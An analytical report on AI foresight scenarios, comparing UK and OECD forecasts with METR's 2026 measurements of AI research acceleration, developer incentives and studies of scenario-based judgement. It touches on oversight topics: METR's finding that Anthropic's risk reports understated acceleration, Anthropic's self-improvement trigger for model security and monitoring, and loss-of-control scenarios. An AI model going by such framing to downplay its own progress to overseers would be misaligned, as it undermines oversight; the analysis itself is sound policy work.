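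The unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October, affect this result. thezvi concedes that with only the public models, one could argue that there had been a single jump and otherwise no change of pace. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published its own estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's estimate was higher because it included the newer systems.

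An outsider who lacked this information could have been wrong by years. If they assumed the old pace and expected a milestone in ten years, it would arrive in five at a sustained doubling of that pace, in nearly eight at 1.3 times, and in a little over three at 3 times. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave its dates in April and May, before Anthropic had trained those three models and six months before METR published its findings, so the median of 2050 does not reflect either.

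METR measured a pace rather than a date, though, and the pace may not carry over to other work. The index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. METR also guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but called this very uncertain.

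The assessment also shows why staff impressions are a poor substitute for data. In informal polls, employees using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up employees does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. Suppose a research project is half staff work and half waiting for computers to run experiments. If only the staff work becomes 12 times as fast, the project takes 0.5/12 + 0.5, or about 54 per cent, of the original time, which is less than a twofold speedup.

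Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from METR's report and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In its summary, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. METR adds that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to fit the evidence together.

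The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for the full report in November 2026. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December to give the committee more than the public had, because the missing material was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day that these concerns did not prevent Anthropic from sharing it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee had already heard that independent evaluators have no guaranteed access to developers' systems.

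### What developers gain

Sociologists have studied why people who build a technology tend to promise a lot for it. In *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (2006), Mads Borup, Nik Brown, Kornelia Konrad and Harro van Lente argue that expectations attract money and staff, guide research and lead governments to accommodate the technology. Once enough people accept a promise, it becomes a requirement, because investors expect it and rivals fear being left behind. A developer that names an early date for AGI may therefore help AGI arrive sooner, and the developer benefits even if the date proves wrong.

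Anthropic had a large financial interest in early dates for advanced AI in the autumn of 2026. While METR was examining its data, the company was preparing what could be the biggest initial public offering in history, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Buyers would pay more for the shares if they believed the company's products would soon do most office work.

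Developers can also gain from making progress look slow, for example when they want to avoid new rules. METR compared Anthropic's August risk report with internal data and judged that the report understated the acceleration. METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the company's argument that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. These findings do not prove a motive, but they do mean that an official cannot correct for a developer's interest simply by adding a few years to every date.

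Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September for the industry to slow down, which seems to go against his company's interest. But critics close to the Trump administration have long accused Anthropic of using alarm to justify strict rules that would favour it over competitors. Outsiders have interests too. A safety organisation may find it easier to raise money if danger seems close, and a professor may be reluctant to believe that a rival approach is about to succeed.

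Anthropic's surveys of its staff and the public offer a partial test of whether inside information or self-interest explains developers' optimism. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un'IA da Nobel entro il 2030* reports that about a quarter of each group thought current AI could design, run and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would. Nine in ten staff expected AI to do this by 2027, compared with 38 per cent of the public. TecnoAndroid argues that if privileged access explained this gap, the two groups should also have disagreed about current AI.

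That argument is weaker than it looks, because an employee who has tried several unreleased models in a row learns how quickly they are improving, even if the latest one still cannot run a study alone. In METR's data, too, the unreleased models mattered mainly as evidence of how fast models were improving.

Experience of using AI explains some of the gap. The surveys asked about eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. Among Americans who had never used AI, 28 per cent expected it to manage at least seven of the tasks by 2030, compared with 56 per cent of those who regularly used it at work and 96 per cent of Anthropic's staff. Even if using AI explained the whole difference between the first two groups, a gap of 40 percentage points would remain between regular users and staff. Staff have larger budgets for AI tools and early access to new models, according to IT之家's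 *Anthropic 内部调查*. They also chose to work at Anthropic, and people who expected little of AI would have been less likely to apply. The surveys cannot separate the effect of this selection from the effects of knowledge or financial interest.

Public opinion also changes, so comparisons with it depend on when the poll was taken. When the polling firm Morning Consult repeated the Nobel question in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting such a discovery by 2030 had risen from 39 to 44 per cent.

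Some developers gave early dates for advanced AI before they had much to gain from doing so. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, wrote on his blog in 2011 that his average estimate for human-level AI was 2028, and in 2023 he still gave it a 50% chance by that year. DeepMind was a small start-up when he wrote the post, years before anyone could sell a language model. His consistency is some evidence that he believes the estimate, but not that the estimate is accurate.

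### Whom the foresight bodies consulted

Hobbs and colleagues interviewed eight academics and Jonas Sandbrink of Britain's AI Security Institute for the OECD's scenarios. None of the nine worked for a developer. They came from four continents and included Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, who had both put their names to the UN advisers' view that AGI might well come within the decade. Industry contributed only later, through the expert group that reviewed the drafts.

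The interviewers asked all nine experts when, if ever, AI with little or no human input would outperform people at most relevant abilities. They published only a summary of the answers, without any years or the number of experts who held each view. If one of the nine had changed their mind, the share holding a given view would have shifted by 11 percentage points.

The Government Office for Science named 16 outside reviewers and advisers for its 2026 scenarios. Eight came from universities, five from think tanks and similar organisations, and three from companies: Legg of Google DeepMind, Rossi of IBM and an engineer from the consultancy Mott MacDonald. None came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Officials from 13 departments and agencies took part in the workshops. The office does not disclose what any adviser recommended, so outsiders cannot tell whether Legg's early date influenced the scenarios.

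Other exercises made different choices. The Centre for Future Generations used advisers without direct industry ties, while the Ottawa workshop and the Forecasting Research Institute's panel included people from industry. The differences between the scenarios should not be attributed to these choices. The lowest British scenario assumes much more capable AI than the OECD's stall scenario does, but the British team also finished its work later and had newer evidence. The more practical drawback of interviewing no developer staff is that the British team could not ask what the companies had already seen. Employees might have refused to answer, or answered in their employer's interest, but an interviewer can ask a company to support its date and can note when it declines.

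The reports also describe developers' claims differently. Hobbs and colleagues write that several leading developers "state their goal as developing AGI", which leaves open whether the companies will succeed. They give no company's target date in that passage, so an official would not learn from it how soon some developers expect to reach AGI. Cass-Beggs and da Mota give the developers' date of 2027, with a warning about exaggeration.

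The Government Office for Science was less careful in one place. In its introduction it writes that AI crossed critical thresholds in 2025, "having been found to 'substantially increase the risk of severe misuse'". The source is an Anthropic press release, but a reader who skipped the reference would assume that an independent body, such as a government laboratory, had made the finding. Anthropic had been more guarded about at least one of its models that year. When it tightened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had not yet determined whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold.

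### How to weigh the sources

A fair method would not exclude developers or give every source an equal vote. It would ask how likely each source was to make its statement if the statement were false. Suppose an official thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI will automate most AI research by 2030, and a developer then announces that it will. If the developer would almost certainly say this when it was true (95 per cent) and would probably say it anyway to please investors (80 per cent), the announcement should hardly change the official's mind:

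0.20 × 0.95 / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.80) = 0.23

Now suppose an independent evaluator with access to internal data reaches the same conclusion. The evaluator would do so 70 per cent of the time if the conclusion were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. Starting again from 20 per cent, the official should raise the estimate to 47 per cent. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a few weeks of inspection can be more informative than years of announcements.

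By the same calculation, bad news carries surprising weight. In this example, a developer would fail to announce an early date 5 per cent of the time if automation were coming by 2030, and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. If the developer admitted that its goal had slipped beyond 2030, the official should therefore cut the estimated chance of automation by that date from 20 per cent to about 6 per cent.

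A foresight body would need more information to apply this reasoning than most AI exercises have published. For each source, it would have to record the exact milestone, the date of the statement, the evidence the person had seen and what the person or their employer stood to gain. It would report the spread of answers along with the median, and keep every group's short-term forecasts to compare their accuracy later. It would also treat several developers who repeat the same argument as closer to one source than to several.

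Developers' private evidence is the hardest to handle. A government that cannot inspect it must either trust the developer or ignore what may be the best information available. METR's assessment only partly solved this problem, for one company over 11 weeks. The Commons committee has proposed a regulator with legal powers to require independent checks of developers' safety claims. If such a regulator could also confidentially examine the pace of research, foresight teams could use its findings without having to publish the secrets behind them.

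## How well the scenarios have held up

Foresight teams can check much of their earlier work without developers' private data, because METR and others keep publishing test results. None of the main scenario sets has reached its horizon year of 2030, so nobody can yet say which scenario came closest. But if a scenario describes the weakest AI its writers thought plausible for 2030, and AI in 2026 is already stronger, they set that minimum too low.

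Results from 2026 can rule out slow scenarios, but the fastest ones can only be ruled out much later, because developers seldom lose an ability that their models have gained. The scenarios that survive as a set ages will therefore lean towards rapid progress, so their survival is weak evidence that they are right.

### Delays in publication

The Government Office for Science produced its first set of scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, and warned that parts of it might soon become dated. It published the set 17 months later. In that time, METR's time horizon for software tasks would have grown about fivefold if it doubled every seven months, or nineteenfold if it doubled every four. The office replaced the set less than 14 months after publication.

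Hobbs and colleagues were quicker, publishing in February 2026 with evidence up to October 2025. Even in those four months, the time horizon would have grown by half at the slower rate and doubled at the faster one.

The British office tried to make its 2026 scenarios go out of date more slowly by describing which cognitive tasks people would still do better than AI in 2030, instead of following the progress of individual models.

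### What the British office changed

In an annex to its 2026 report, the Government Office for Science matches each new scenario with an old one and explains the main differences.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes in score | Reason the office gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Use from 2 to 1, access raised from 1 | AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, since developers would find new uses even for existing systems |
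| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 | The scenario now represents a slowdown |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Use from 3 to 5 | Many firms would have to adopt AI before it displaced workers widely |
| Advanced AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 | Loss of control and an AI race are now its main themes |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | | It overlapped with Knife Edge |
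| None | Augmented Growth | New | The set needed a better balance of risks and opportunities |

The largest change is to the capability scale itself, so comparing scores alone would wrongly suggest that the office had lowered its view of AI's capabilities. In AI Disappoints, a score of 1 meant that AI had improved "somewhat since the early 2020s". In Slow Burn, the same score means AI substantially more capable than the systems of 2026. Open Frontier scores two points lower than Wild West, the 2023 scenario it replaced, but its AI outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity, while the AI in Wild West was only "moderately capable".

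Progress by 2026 fell within the 2023 range, but the range was wide enough to make that an easy test. The office has since dropped the lower end of the range but kept some of the story that went with it. In Slow Burn, investors still lose money and many organisations still hold back.

Two of the office's general findings from 2023 have held up better. It expected a few large companies to dominate the most advanced AI over the next few years, and in 2026 they still did. It also expected evaluators to struggle to test increasingly general systems, as METR has.

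### The OECD's curves against METR's measurements

METR's estimates had already passed the OECD's stall limit of 274 minutes in December 2025. In February 2026, the month the OECD paper appeared, they reached the 12 hours that the British office cites.

A change in the test complicates the comparison between 12 hours and the OECD's curves. In January, METR (2026) had enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. GPT-5's horizon was 214 minutes on the new test, instead of the 137 minutes that Hobbs and colleagues start from. The table applies their rules to both starting points, counting from August 2025.

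| Path | 12 hours, from 137 minutes | 12 hours, from 214 minutes | 16 hours, from 214 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Never (limit 4.6 hours) | Never (limit 7.1 hours) | Never (limit 7.1 hours) |
| Slows | Spring 2027 | Autumn 2026 | Early 2027 |
| Continues | End of 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
| Accelerates | November 2026 | End of July 2026 | October 2026 |
| METR's estimate | February 2026 | February 2026 | May 2026 |

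By METR's best estimates, AI reached both task lengths about five months earlier than even the accelerating path projected, when that path starts from the fairer 214 minutes. The 16-hour figure is for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, in the newsletter Faster, Please!, described that result as the upper limit of what METR's test could measure.

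The February estimate alone could not rule out any of the four OECD paths. METR's confidence interval for the model it measured, Claude Opus 4.6, ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The first doubling takes seven months on every path, so all four predict about 6.5 hours six months after the start. Both that figure and the stall path's limit of 7.1 hours are within METR's interval.

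Better evidence against a stall comes from shorter tasks, which METR can measure more reliably. GPT-5 could complete 26-minute tasks with 80 per cent success, so the stall path would level off at 52 minutes. In May 2026 METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of 3 hours and 6 minutes at the same success rate. Even if the new test raised GPT-5's figure by the same proportion as it did at 50 per cent success, the stall path would level off at only about 81 minutes.

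Other weaknesses affect all the recent figures. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent but those of earlier models by less, which makes the trend less steep. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are unrealistic because a computer can score all of them, none requires cooperation with other agents, and few penalise mistakes.

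METR changed its test again in November. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

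### Shorter tasks in real work

Developers' records of their own work give much lower figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That implies a 50 per cent horizon of less than four hours, which is below the OECD's stall limit.

The two levels are not directly comparable, because METR times people who are new to a task, while a specialist who knows the project may finish it several times faster. The growth in OpenAI's figures is more informative. In March its agents completed 23 per cent of tasks lasting two to four hours, and by October they completed 35 per cent of tasks lasting four to eight hours. They did better on tasks twice as long, which suggests that the horizon at those success rates had more than doubled in seven months, at least as fast as on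 the OECD's continuing path.

AI's ability to complete tasks reliably has advanced more slowly. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. He finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools, but reports that other reasonable adjustments would not change the overall conclusion.

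The research group Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, even though two of them led its general index of AI capability (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). So the OECD's stall scenario does not match progress after 2025, but its description of AI that needs people to check its work still fits much of 2026.

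### Mathematics and the slowest paths

Slow Burn is the weakest AI that the British office considers plausible for 2030. In that scenario AI supports scientific advances but remains limited at producing novel insights. The office's scale adds that AI with the lowest capability score "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs". Within six months of publication, mathematical results had put that limit in doubt:

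- On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. According to Retraction Watch, the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error.
- On 2 December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether a broad class of operations on infinite-dimensional spaces must always leave some smaller part of the space within itself. An internal model found a counterexample.
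- In six papers dated 4 December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. It constructed spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but never smoothly.

A counterexample that mathematicians had failed to find for decades is a novel insight in any ordinary sense. On this point, AI in 2026 has already exceeded the minimum capability in the British scenarios for 2030.

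A defender of the scenario could reply that mathematics is one of the checkable fields in which training by reward works best. In Slow Burn, AI outperforms experts in such fields. The examples given are software engineering, cybersecurity and optimisation, but mathematics clearly belongs with them. People also chose the problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given its model about 4,000 of them, and deciding which problems deserve attention is the kind of open-ended work that people still do in Slow Burn.

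This reply supports the scenario's main distinction but not its wording, because the office ruled out autonomous breakthroughs in all fields, including checkable ones. METR's November tests also support the distinction. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Progress is uneven even among checkable subjects. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the OpenAI model set a record in mathematics but trailed an Anthropic model in software.

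The OECD's slower paths have held up less well on mathematics. On the stall path, AI in 2030 can do "some university level mathematics". On the slowing path, it reaches researcher-level structured reasoning by then, which the December results had already met or passed in mathematics. Hobbs and colleagues included a variant of the stall path in which theorem provers and other narrow tools improve but general abilities do not. They set no limit on how much the theorem provers could improve, so no mathematical result could count against that variant.

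Whether the skill carries over to work that is hard to check matters more for policy. The British office lists this among the developments that could bring AGI before 2030. Informed people still draw opposite conclusions from the evidence of late 2026. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' failures on open-ended tasks did not surprise him. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had earlier moved his dates later, now expects an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

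### Old starting points and faulty reasoning

Suppose a scenario written in early 2024 began with AI that could handle four-minute software tasks, and assumed that firms would hire fewer junior programmers once AI could handle day-long ones. By 2026 the starting point is badly out of date, but the reasoning about firms may still be correct. If it is, the scenario has become more urgent, and planners can keep it after updating the starting point with new numbers. They would need a new scenario if the reasoning were faulty.

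The OECD's stall scenario mainly needs new numbers, since AI could still stop improving in 2027 for the reasons Hobbs and colleagues gave. Doubling METR's May estimate, as they did with the estimate for GPT-5, would give a new limit of 32 hours. But if the team raised the limit after every record, no result could contradict the scenario. The team would also have to set a date by which the stall must begin for the scenario to remain plausible.

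Some of the British revisions corrected errors in reasoning. The 2023 scenario about job losses assumed only moderate use of AI. The office later recognised that losses on that scale would require far more firms to adopt it, a mistake it could have found without new evidence. Events also contradicted the experts' assumption that very capable AI would come with tightly controlled access. By 2026 the gap between open and closed models had narrowed despite rapid progress, and an open model typically matched a closed one after about three months. A department that relied on that assumption would have expected dangerous abilities to stay in few hands for longer.

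Canada's AI Futures Policy Lab met in 2018 and set its scenarios in 2028, so they provide an older test of how well scenarios hold up. OpenAI released its first GPT model that year, four years before ChatGPT. Anyone using ten-year scenarios from that time needs to know which conclusions depend on what AI could do in 2018. A list of jobs that AI could perform would probably need replacing, but a question about who must answer for a wrong automated decision could be as useful in 2028 as it was in 2018.

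### Indicators and triggers for an update

The Government Office for Science suggests using its scenarios for early warning and recommends tracking the trends behind them, but does not say which results would lead it to revise the scenarios. An update trigger would specify those results in advance, much as the milestones proposed in Ottawa would for policy changes.

Anthropic has a trigger of this kind for its own safety measures. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes it as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August 2026 the company did not believe it had reached this point. METR's November estimate put the company almost exactly at this threshold, with a wide margin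 of error. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

The case illustrates two choices that anyone setting a trigger has to make. They must decide whether the best estimate is enough when the range of uncertainty includes values on both sides of the line, and whether an expected result counts as well as an observed one. A foresight body could build these choices into a short procedure:

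1. Record the date, the test version and the starting value behind each scenario.
2. Name a result that would make the scenario implausible, and say how certain the measurement must be.
3. Include at least one indicator of work that a computer cannot easily check.
4. Decide which results call for new numbers and which call for new reasoning.
5. Fix a date for the next review even if no trigger is reached.

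A strict rule for the OECD's stall path might require METR's whole confidence interval to lie above the limit of 7.1 hours. The February estimate would not have met it, because the interval began at 5 hours. A looser rule based on the best estimate would have triggered an update that month. Noise makes a loose rule risky, since a 20 per cent correction can lower an estimate from 15 hours to 12, back below a trigger set at 14. But a false alarm does little harm if the response is only a page of new figures. It makes sense to use the loose rule for updating numbers and the strict one for rewriting scenarios, which can take experts months.

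No single indicator is likely to remain useful until 2030. In January, METR (2026) cautioned against reading much into time horizons of months or years, because its tasks are self-contained while most projects of that length require people to work together. OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to publish indicators of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Such figures could eventually replace METR's horizons in a trigger, though officials would need to be able to check them independently.

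Regular reviews would limit the damage if every indicator failed. The British office took 31 months to replace scenarios it had written for the November 2023 summit. If the time horizon doubled every seven months, it would grow about 21-fold in 31 months, but it would not quite double between reviews held every six months.

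## What studies show about scenarios, judgement and policy

Keeping scenarios up to date is worth the effort only if they help officials judge or decide better. Psychologists and management researchers have been testing this since the early 1980s, mostly with students. They have good evidence that scenarios change what people think, but much less evidence that the change is an improvement.

### Why a detailed story seems more likely

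People commit the conjunction fallacy when they judge two events together to be more probable than one of them alone, as in the example of a war with China. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people make this mistake when they think about the future. They asked 245 Canadian students how likely certain events were in the following year. Half judged an event on its own, and the other half judged it together with a possible cause. Tversky and Kahneman put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of whom were professional analysts and many of whom had used scenarios in their work.

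| Who answered | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The United States and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

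The forecasters rated a diplomatic breakdown more than three times as likely when the question included a reason for it. Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave contradictory answers. An official who reads a scenario is in the same position, because they see the story without the outcome on its own for comparison.

The error depends largely on the causal link. In another test, 58 per cent of 115 students thought a man picked at random was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question instead paired the heart attack with the age of a second, unrelated man, the share fell to 29 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the effect would be if the cause occurred, and don't allow enough for the chance that the cause won't occur.

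A story about AI can mislead in the same way. In this invented example, each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Chance of the story so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the research at a leading developer by 2028 | 80% | 80% |
| AI progress then accelerates sharply | 70% | 56% |
| AI outperforms experts at nearly all office work by 2030 | 70% | 39% |
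| Governments relax safety checks for fear of falling behind | 60% | 24% |
| A major accident follows | 80% | 19% |

Each step is more likely than not, but the whole story has only a 19 per cent chance of happening. A reader who finds each step convincing could easily conclude that the accident will probably happen.

The calculation can also understate the risk. The 19 per cent covers only this route to an accident, and there may be others. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a major accident whenever the story breaks off before its last step, the total chance rises to about 26 per cent. A sceptic would also be wrong to multiply the chances of each step considered alone. Governments might be unlikely to relax safety checks in general but quite likely to do so during a race.

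Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities. They also warned that people who imagine a plan as a series of likely steps tend to overlook the many unlikely ways it could fail. If an emergency shutdown plan can fail in ten independent ways, each with a 5 per cent chance, it will fail about 40 per cent of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰), even though a story about any single failure would seem far-fetched.

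People make the error much less often when they count cases, such as how many men out of 100, than when they judge a probability. A foresight team could therefore ask readers to imagine 100 versions of 2030 and say how many include the accident, and how many include both the accident and the race.

### Whether scenarios make people less sure

If people believe detailed stories too readily, planners might use that weakness to counter people's tendency to be overconfident about the future. A vivid account of an outcome they had ignored may persuade them to take it seriously. Paul Schoemaker made this argument in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) and tested the effect on confidence in two experiments. Business students forecast quantities such as a profit margin or market share and gave a range around each forecast. Their ranges were wider after they had used scenarios.

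Widening ranges improves them only if they were too narrow. If someone gives 90 per cent ranges for 100 quantities, about 90 of the true values should fall inside them. If only 60 do, the ranges should be wider, but if 90 already do, widening them would make them less informative.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, found the opposite. They asked psychology students to forecast figures such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population up to five decades ahead. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group.

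In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues point to two differences that may explain the conflict. Only the 1996 experiment had a control group, and the business students knew more about what they were forecasting. The researchers also measured different things, and a person can feel surer of a best guess while accepting that the result could fall in a wider range.

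Showing people opposing scenarios does not reliably moderate their forecasts either. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports an experiment in which some participants saw two opposing scenarios and based a forecast on one of them. Their forecasts were more extreme in the direction of that scenario, and they were more confident in them. An official who reads the British office's Slow Burn beside its Take-Off might therefore expect less disruption from Slow Burn and more from Take-Off than if they had read each alone.

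Giving people best and worst cases can also make their decisions worse. In an experiment on production planning, participants who received both chose output levels further from the optimum because their forecasts were less accurate. They concentrated on the scenario that matched the latest sales figure and discounted the other. Officials could make the same mistake with AI by treating each impressive release as evidence for the fastest scenario and each disappointing one as evidence for the slowest.

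### Whether scenarios change decisions

Framing bias is the tendency to choose differently depending on how the same facts are worded. A minister might approve a retraining scheme described as keeping 90 per cent of workers in jobs but reject the same scheme described as leaving 10 per cent unemployed. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias. By the students' own ratings, it also improved the quality of their decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but someone who has just finished an absorbing exercise may feel that they decided well whether or not they did.

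A laboratory game gives firmer evidence that scenarios can improve a choice. Players in *Overcoming strategic persistence* ran a strategy over several rounds and had to change it to succeed. Scenario analysis helped them switch, mainly by making them believe in a new strategy, though the effect depended on how well they had been doing. The game's designers knew that switching was right, but a ministry seldom knows whether it should change a policy. A method that encourages change would do harm if the old policy were still better.

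Phadnis and colleagues worked with practitioners instead of students. They ran one-day workshops on freight transport for a state transport department, an ocean port and a federal agency in the United States. The participants, chosen by the hosts for their knowledge, included company executives, transport planners and military staff. Before the first two workshops, participants said whether the host should make each of about 15 investments, such as a road or a rail line, over the next 30 years, and how sure they were.

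In the morning each group studied one scenario. Its members divided 100 points among the investments by how useful each would be in that future, and vetoed any that would be wasteful. In the afternoon everyone compared the results from all the scenarios. The experts answered the original questions again after each stage.

By the end of the day, the experts at the port had changed either their recommendation or their confidence in 198 of 285 judgements. Their average confidence only rose from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent, because increases and decreases cancelled out. Experts at the state department changed 189 of 343 judgements, again with no clear overall shift in confidence. These results support neither of the earlier student experiments. An evaluator who checked only average confidence would have missed most of the effect.

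The direction of the change depended on the scenario. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment, they became more favourable 63 per cent of the time if their group had found it useful in its scenario, and less favourable 69 per cent of the time if the group had found it wasteful. Experts who had been certain from the start changed 37 per cent of their judgements after the first stage, compared with 71 per cent for the whole group.

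Phadnis and colleagues assigned the scenarios partly at random, so an expert's advice at midday depended to some extent on chance. A department that studies only some of the available scenarios, as the British health department did, should expect its preferences to shift towards policies that suit those scenarios.

The third workshop tested whether scenarios made people prefer flexible plans. Twenty-seven experts chose among four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later. The least flexible option's share of choices fell from 65 to 50 per cent, while the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12 to 23 per cent. This is encouraging for anyone who wants governments to prepare for AI in stages, but the questionnaire stated which options were more flexible, so some experts may have guessed what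 the exercise was meant to teach.

None of the three workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice. A day of discussion with well-informed colleagues might have changed many judgements even without scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues did not try to show that the new judgements were better, which would be hard to establish for a port that will be in use for 30 years.

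The workshops are the closest of these experiments to government work, because all three hosts planned public infrastructure. The results from business students apply less well to government, because a student choosing a firm's strategy has one main aim and decides alone. An official has to balance several aims, persuade other departments and pass the advice to a minister who did not attend the workshop. The findings are also harder to apply to AI, because the freight experts knew their subject from long experience and nobody has comparable experience of AI that outperforms experts.

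### Whether scenario work reaches government decisions

The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009) reviewed 52 works that evaluated scenarios or the ways organisations use them. It found "little compelling evidence" for the large benefits that supporters often claim. Co-author Robert Lempert of RAND had helped develop robust decision making, a method of planning with many futures, so the finding did not come from an opponent of such planning.

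Only one of the 52 works compared the performance of organisations that used scenarios with that of organisations that did not. It covered British water companies and computer consultancies, and linked scenario planning to higher profits and returns on capital, though the results for the water companies were mixed. The link may arise because successful firms have more time and money for scenarios. The reviewers found no work that checked whether organisations did better after using scenarios to choose robust strategies, the benefit that matters most to a government.

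Several works help explain why scenarios often lead to discussion but no decision. Managers may reject a scenario if it describes a threat they have no workable way to meet. Pierre Wack reported that Shell's early scenarios interested managers without affecting their decisions, and concluded that scenarios had to challenge how managers understood the world. A future like the Ottawa workshop's Rogue ASI does challenge officials' assumptions, but they may still dismiss it unless it comes with a workable response.

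Governments face further obstacles. Each department deals with part of a problem, so there may be no single client responsible for acting on the results. Ministers also have short-term concerns that a report about 2030 cannot remove. A review of foresight in general, summarised by the European Environment Agency, found that it had limited relevance to practical policy decisions. Climate scenarios mostly supported further modelling, although they also helped to frame public debate. Axel Volkery and Teresa Ribeiro, who oversaw the agency's review, found in their own article that year that the use and impact of scenarios in public policy varied considerably.

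Scenario teams have also been poor at imagining surprises. In 1999 an American commission on national security examined 20 sets of security scenarios and found that they tended to extend current worries into the future. Of another 22 scenario studies, half included no sudden break with the past. Nearly all of the other half came from group discussion and intuition, and none came from computer models. This is a reason for teams writing AI scenarios to keep some futures that fail a formal consistency check.

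A water agency in southern California offers rare evidence on what public decision-makers want from an account of the future. At a series of workshops, managers, technical staff and elected officials considered how climate change might affect the agency's plans. They compared three ways of presenting the uncertainty:

- **Traditional scenarios** were the easiest to understand and seemed the most objective, but gave less of the information needed to evaluate the agency's plans.
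- **Probability forecasts** gave more of that information but were harder to understand and explain.
- **Scenario discovery**, in which analysts use a computer to find the conditions under which a plan fails, gave the most valuable information for choosing a plan. It was also the hardest to understand and seemed the least objective.

These are participants' opinions, so they cannot show which presentation led to the best plan. But they suggest that popularity is a poor measure of a scenario set's value, since the version participants found easiest to understand was not the one they found most useful for planning.

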